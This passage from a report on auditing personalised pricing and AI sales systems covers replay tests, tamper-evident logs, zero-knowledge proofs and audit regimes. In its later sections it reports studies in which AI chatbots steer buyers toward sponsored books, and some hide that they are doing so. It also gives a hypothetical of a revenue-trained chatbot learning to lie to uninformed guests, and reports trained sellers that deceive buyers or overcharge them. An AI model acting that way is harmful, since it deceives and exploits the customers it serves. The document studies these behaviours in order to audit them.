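The two estimates come from the same prices, so they move closely together, but the usual approach treats them as independent and leaves out the last term. Including the term cut the standard error by 92% on average. The number of insurers with a statistically significant shift rose from none to all 34, and 16 of those shifts also exceeded the 10% threshold set by Huang and Hooker.

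This is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination than it seems. By the algebra of regression, the shift equals the premium gap multiplied by a number that depends only on the zip codes. That number is about 0.09 for insurers at both ends of the range, so any insurer with a clear gap would also show a clear shift. The claims costs also combined all insurers' figures from 2012 to 2014, which may differ from what each insurer used to set its 2017 premiums. Insurers objected to ProPublica's original analysis on similar grounds.

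The statistical correction should apply to retail prices whenever the software is deterministic, but we can't infer from the Illinois results how common price gaps are in shops. Deciding what to control for is hard in insurance, because insurers have a legitimate reason to charge riskier drivers more. It should be easier in shops, where a box of eggs costs about the same to sell to any customer. The market state changes constantly for hotels and airlines, so an auditor needs an accurate record of it for every quote. Retailers may not know their customers' race or income, so an auditor would have to estimate these traits, which adds error.

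Huang and Hooker also recommend that the auditor set a tolerance in advance and choose between three verdicts, which would help with almost any pledge. A firm passes if the whole confidence interval for the price gap is within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the auditor reports that she has insufficient information. With a tolerance of 1%, an outside test that put the hotel's surcharge between −1.7% and 2.7% would be inconclusive, and the hotel couldn't advertise it as a pass.

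### Making the logs hard to alter

A replay test is reliable only if the log is complete and accurate, and a dishonest firm could delete the quotes that broke its pledge before the auditor arrived. Tamper-evident logs make this much harder. For each quote, the firm computes a short code, or fingerprint, from the quote and the previous fingerprint. If somebody later changes one quote, every fingerprint after it changes too. The firm publishes the latest fingerprint each day, so an auditor can check that the log still matches it.

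Software developers have used similar methods for years. *Right to History* (2026) describes a public log covering billions of the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and cites research in which a proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes. The method also takes little computing time. The prototype in *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 events a second on a single processor core. At that rate, one core would need around six hours to record a billion prices, for a retailer that shows that many in a day.

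The main weakness of a price log is that the firm may never record some quotes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a log for AI agents, explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event is recorded. A retailer could address this by giving each shopper a signed receipt showing the quoted price. A shopper whose receipt doesn't match any entry in the log would then have evidence that a quote is missing.

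Somebody also has to review the log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that logging can support oversight but doesn't satisfy a duty of oversight by itself. The auditor should choose a sample only after the firm has committed to the log. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) goes further and proposes a way to keep a company from knowing which of its answers the auditor will count, so that it would have to falsify many more to hide unfair treatment.

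### Proving a price without revealing the program

A firm may not want anyone else to run its pricing software. In principle, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. A hotel, for example, would first publish a commitment, a code that ties it to one pricing program without revealing the program. With each quote, such as Ben's $130, it would then prove that this program produces that price from certain inputs. If the inputs include no customer fields, Ben would know that the program didn't use his booking history directly.

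Fabi and Leloup (2026) designed a similar system for electricity in *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets*. Neighbours trade solar power at prices that depend only on total supply, total demand and the grid's tariffs. Proofs show that the totals match each household's private figures and that every household pays the right amount. In a simulation, producing a proof for eight households took 2.4 seconds.

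Fabi and Leloup assume that the meter readings are accurate, and a hotel's proof would likewise depend on accurate inputs. If the hotel put an estimate of Ben's income in a field called "local demand", it could produce a valid proof for a personalised price, so an auditor would still have to check where the inputs came from.

Proofs for machine learning models take much more computation. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) cites an overhead of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times for general-purpose methods, though specialised methods are faster. In tests for *zkComposer* (2026), an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove a short text that a language model had produced in 0.095 seconds, roughly 1,600 times as long. The overview *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a model with 8 billion parameters, but only 2.2 seconds for an image model, down from 88.3 seconds with an earlier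 system.

Many pricing models are probably closer in size to the image model than to a large language model. The hotel could also prove a random sample of quotes instead of every one. At 2.2 seconds each, 10,000 proofs would take about six hours. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) provides an open-source system that handles many kinds of model, so firms may not need to design a proof from scratch.

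A firm could also prove properties of the model as a whole. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, took 343 seconds to prove how fairly a secret model with 47 million parameters treats two groups. The result holds only if the people using the model match the summary statistics used in the proof. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a firm prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset without revealing the model or the data. The method covers a type of model that works well on tables of data and is therefore a plausible choice for pricing.

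Retailers cannot buy any of this off the shelf. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and rated the method as still needing research and development. For most pledges, a replay test by an auditor both sides trust would be simpler, but cryptography would be more useful when no such auditor exists.

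### Who audits, who pays and what they publish

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over discrimination in how it showed housing adverts provides a useful model. Meta agreed to keep differences between the people eligible to see an advert and the people who saw it within set limits. It proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. According to the Justice Department (2023), Meta must supply any information needed to verify its results, and a court resolves disputes over what that includes.

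Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) is public and reports results against numerical targets. For example, Meta had to keep the difference by sex to 10% or less for at least 91.7% of the larger adverts. Meta reported 95.1%, and Guidehouse calculated the same figure. But the individual data weren't available, so Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied and used invented data to test Meta's method. This made it easier to confirm Meta's arithmetic than the original counts. An auditor of prices should therefore insist on individual quotes.

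A firm that makes a voluntary pledge can choose its own auditor, limit what she sees and replace her if she is too strict. It would be better for a regulator to approve the auditor for a fixed term, even if the firm pays. When many hotels use the same vendor's pricing software, one audit of that software could cover much of the work for all of them, although auditors would still need to check each hotel's coupons and data.

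Inspection could be expensive if a firm has to rebuild its systems. Large British insurers told the FCA that complying with its reforms cost them an average of £6.3 million at first and £1.2 million a year afterwards. Those figures cover much more than audits, and firms with high costs may have been more likely to reply. A firm that already logs its quotes could presumably run a replay test for far less.

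Firms such as Uber regard their pricing methods as trade secrets. They can reasonably withhold the pricing formula, which rivals could copy or use to predict each other's prices. But secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a replay test, because an auditor can run it on the firm's own computers under a confidentiality agreement and publish only how many quotes she tested, how many prices changed and by how much. She should also list the fields she didn't swap and any systems she didn't test, since a firm could otherwise pass by keeping its coupons out of the audit.

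### A pledge that somebody could check

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that an audit needs a definite claim, a scope and criteria for judging the evidence. Most existing pledges supply only part of this. The sample pledge below, written for a hotel company, numbers each set of prices so that "the same moment" can be checked. Two guests with the same number but different prices would have proof of a breach. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company doesn't create a separate set of prices for each guest.

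Under the pledge, the company could still charge more on Tuesdays because business travellers tolerate higher prices. It could not offer secret coupons or run random price tests on individual guests, which some companies would find too restrictive.

> The company makes these promises for all bookings on its own website and app from 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029. Everyone who requests the same room, dates and booking terms at the same moment will see the same price, including fees, before discounts. Each quote will show the number of the price set in force, and the same number will always mean the same prices. The software that sets these prices will receive no data about an individual guest, account, household, device or internet connection, and no estimate based on such data, but it may use totals, such as the number of rooms booked. The company will offer only discounts whose size and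 conditions it has published, and everyone who meets the conditions will get the same discount. Price tests may compare different hotels or different days, but not different guests at the same moment. These promises cover any vendor that sets prices or discounts for the company. The company will log every quote with its inputs, the software version and any amount charged. It will give each guest a signed receipt, publish a daily fingerprint of the log and keep the log for two years. Every six months, an auditor approved by the consumer protection regulator will choose at least 10,000 logged quotes at random and rerun them with other guests' data, through every system that affects the amount charged. The auditor will publish the number of prices that changed and the size of the changes. Any change that a published discount doesn't explain is a breach, which the company will report publicly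 within 30 days, and it will refund every guest who paid too much.

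## Auditing other AI systems that work against the customer

A hotel could keep the sample pledge and still use Ben's data against him, because the pledge covers only the price of a given room. The hotel could use his data to decide which rooms its website shows him first, what it offers him if he tries to cancel his membership, or what its chatbot tells him about the cheaper rooms. These decisions are harder to audit than a price because they can't be reduced to one number.

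### When the output isn't a price

Suppose Ana and Ben both search for a room on the same night. The top three results cost $90, $100 and $110 for Ana, and $130, $150 and $170 for Ben. Any given room costs the same for both of them, so an auditor who compares prices for the same room will find no difference. The auditor could instead compare the average price of the top results, which is $100 for Ana and $150 for Ben. But Ben may like bigger rooms, in which case the website is showing him what he wants. To tell helpful recommendations from exploitative ones, the auditor needs to know what each customer wanted.

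An auditor has to start cancelling a membership to see the retention offers that companies make to customers who try to leave. If Ana gets half off her membership fee and Ben gets free breakfasts, the auditor must also decide what the breakfasts are worth. An audit that sampled only cancellations would leave out most members, who never try to cancel and so never see an offer. These members may lose the most, as loyal customers of British insurers did.

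Sales conversations are even harder to audit, because a seller can mislead customers without saying anything false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. Some used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

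| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The order of the books made little difference, but the chatbot's words had a large effect. Labels didn't significantly reduce that effect, which suggests that disclosure may not be enough.

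The chatbot rarely fabricated information. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them briefly, so an auditor who only checked whether each statement was true would miss most of the steering. She could still measure it by comparing the lengths of the descriptions. When the chatbot tried openly to persuade, it wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

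It isn't clear how much this hurt the readers. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 to give up their book, and people in all five groups kept it at similar rates. The stakes were also low, since the books cost no more than $10.

### How a revenue target can produce a dishonest seller

The chatbots in that experiment had instructions to persuade. A seller can also learn to mislead people without any such instruction. Suppose the hotel trains a sales chatbot by reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely if they have earned a reward in the past, and that the only reward is revenue. During training the chatbot sometimes claims that $130 is the lowest rate anyone offers, although a rival website sells the same room for $100. With invented chances of booking, the results are:

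| Guest | Books at $100 after an honest reply | Books at $130 after the false claim | Revenue from honesty | Revenue from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has checked other websites | 50% | 10% | $50 | $13 |
| Hasn't checked | 50% | 45% | $50 | $58.50 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell which guests had checked the rival's price, the false claim would raise revenue only if more than about 81% of them hadn't. But guests who have checked often mention the price, so training rewards the chatbot for being honest with them and lying to the rest. Nobody at the hotel asked it to exploit uninformed guests, and an auditor who looked up its objective would see only that the objective is revenue.

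Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen observed something similar in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to haggle over groceries such as rice and soap, and rewarded it according to the share of the gains from trade it captured. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice and the seller would accept as little as $1, the gains from trade were $1.

In the main test, the trained seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's. Training raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the amount at stake, depending on the method. With the more aggressive method, buyers on average paid more than the product was worth to them. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated the trained sellers up to 0.72 points less honest on a scale from 0 to 4.

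This is good evidence that training a model only for profit can harm the other side. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to target uninformed buyers, since the trained seller also got higher prices from buyers who knew its limit. The buyers were untrained copies of the same small model, and people would probably be less willing than those copies to exceed their own limits.

When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, it made offers that the other side could not profitably accept. But its messages were bland pleasantries, much like the untrained model's, so someone reading the transcripts for lies might have noticed nothing wrong.

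Models without extra training are much worse at exploiting an information advantage. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five newer models in this form, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The better-informed side often made misleading claims, yet the less-informed side usually got the better deal, partly because it opened with tougher offers. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found that language models selling to buyers with hidden preferences closed over 99% of deals but earned only slightly more than random pricing and far less than a simple rule for making concessions. A company that trains its sales model to maximise revenue is therefore a bigger concern than one that uses a general-purpose model without further training.

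### Does it help to tell the seller to be fair?

Instructions can make a large difference. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market for expert services, where the buyer can't tell whether she needs the cheap treatment or the expensive one. In a single round without any rules, sellers with no stated goal always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. (Their prompt reminded them that they had no legal duty to solve the buyer's problem, which may have encouraged this.)

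Telling sellers to care only about fairness, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff, eliminated most of the cheating. But the sellers who maximised the total payoff charged so little that they lost money, which few companies would accept, and those told to be fair sold some buyers expensive treatments they didn't need.

When a rule made sellers liable for solving the problem, every buyer got an adequate treatment whatever the sellers' instructions were, though selfish sellers still overcharged. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received helped much less, because the buyer models responded to low prices without accounting for the incentives those prices gave sellers.

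An auditor should ask to see a sales chatbot's instructions, including old versions, since a company can rewrite them in seconds. She shouldn't treat a line about fairness in them as proof that customers got a fair deal.

### Can a buyer's own agent even things out?

In the hotel example, the false claim works only on guests who haven't checked other websites. An AI agent that shops on Ben's behalf could check them all. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers some support for this idea. In its simulations, AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and contractors. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome. They did worse with a more realistic search tool, and worse still when given more results. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

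The price a buyer pays also depends on whose agent is better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled over cars, electronics and houses. Against a strong seller, buyers with weak agents paid 1% to 2% more than a buyer with a strong one. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models and real goods, in an experiment where 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. The median price was $12, and buyers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 paid $2.45 less for the same item than those represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People rated deals made by either model as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice the disadvantage. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

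The buyer's agent may also steer the buyer. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to invented customers' profiles or emails and asked them for flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight models consistently suggested more expensive options to richer customers for the same request. With Claude Opus 4.8, the difference averaged $198 for a flight.

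Suggesting more expensive flights to richer customers doesn't prove harm by itself, since they might want a better seat. It is harder to defend when the customer asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested flights averaging $336 to rich customers and $128 to poor ones, although the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Setting a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

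An AI shopping agent can reveal how much its customer would pay even when it is working for that customer. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for headphones on behalf of customers described in words, such as a consultant who takes long flights. A second model read the conversation and guessed the most the customer would pay. For every $100 increase in the true limit, the guess rose by about $100. Deleting every reference to the customer's job and lifestyle barely weakened this relationship, because the agent's questions and choices were revealing enough. When the agent instead had a secret budget in dollars and no description of the customer, the guess rose by only $21 for every $100 increase in the budget.

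The researchers chose the limits and wrote descriptions to match them, so the guesses may reflect stereotypes more than what real people would pay. Still, both experiments suggest giving a shopping agent a maximum price and as little personal information as possible.

Some buyers' agents might demand proof that the seller followed a fair rule. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, explains why such proof may not settle a dispute. Suppose the hotel promises to leave guests 20% of a stay's value, and Ben's agent insists on 20% too. If the hotel estimates that the stay is worth $200 to Ben, it asks for $160. If his agent estimates $150, the agent will pay at most $120. The hotel can prove that it followed its rule, but the two sides disagree about the stay's value. Proof of the data behind the hotel's estimate would be more relevant, though it could also persuade the agent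 to accept a higher price.

### What compulsory audits have achieved

Two existing laws suggest how audits of such systems might work. New York City has had a law for hiring software since July 2023. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent bias audit in the year before an employer uses the software, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

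Only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). This count doesn't give a reliable compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A company without a published audit might be breaking the law or might not use such software at all. Employers also have little reason to publish bad results. The law doesn't require them to fix a disparity, but a low ratio could attract lawyers and reporters, whereas penalties start at $500 (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026).

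New York City did little to find out which employers should have published audits of their AI hiring tools. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. The city struggled most when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

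The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the question of who is covered, because regulators designate the very large platforms and search engines that must have a yearly audit. All 19 in the first round published one by the end of 2024. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, so auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. In the second round, KPMG (2026) counted 79% of opinions as positive and only 6% as negative. KPMG was presumably counting opinions on individual obligations, most of which a platform can meet and still fail overall. (KPMG also audits TikTok.)

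The quality of these audits is harder to judge. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that some reports used benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the first reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that auditors tested algorithms with inconsistent methods and little technical depth.

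X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and X replaced it instead of working on its recommendations (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Fixed terms approved by a regulator would make it harder for companies to replace strict auditors.

### Which lessons carry over from price audits

Measuring outcomes as well as inputs matters even more for these systems than for prices. When Priyanshu and colleagues hid customers' financial details from the shopping agents, most of the gap between rich and poor disappeared. Hiding details such as employment or neighbourhood left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. An auditor couldn't have predicted these results from a list of permitted data fields alone.

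Auditors should also choose what to compare in advance. A conversation offers so many things to measure that some differences will look significant by chance, and a company could pick the one outcome that makes it look good. New York's law specifies the ratio to calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law leaves open whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision.

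Repeating the audit after every update is harder for systems that keep learning from their customers, and a yearly audit is much too slow for them. Google's second audit under the EU law covered the year to 31 May 2025, and the auditor finished it on 27 August. On the same timetable, nobody would report on a change made in June 2025 until August 2026. The hotel could freeze its chatbot between audits. If it wanted the chatbot to keep learning, it could keep a random group of guests on the last audited version and compare what they booked and paid with what other guests did. As with paired price quotes, both groups would face the same market conditions, so a growing gap would suggest that something the chatbot had learned was causing it.

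The replay test is harder to run on a chatbot, which may give different answers to the same request, so the auditor has to repeat each conversation many times. If a chatbot misled 25% of one group and 20% of another, she would need about 1,090 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She also can't swap Ben's details for Ana's in an old transcript, because what Ben wrote depended on what the chatbot had told him. She has to simulate customers instead, and the accuracy of her results will depend on how realistic the simulation is.

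The biggest difference from auditing prices is that recommendations should often vary between customers. Under the hotel's pledge, any unexplained change in price is a breach, but a chatbot that recommended the same room to a family of five and a business traveller would be useless. Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by testing requests that have a correct answer. For example, simulated guests with different histories could each ask for the cheapest available room, and the auditor could count how often the chatbot offered it first. A hotel could also pledge that its chatbot will offer the cheapest room first when asked, and still make personal recommendations to guests who want them.
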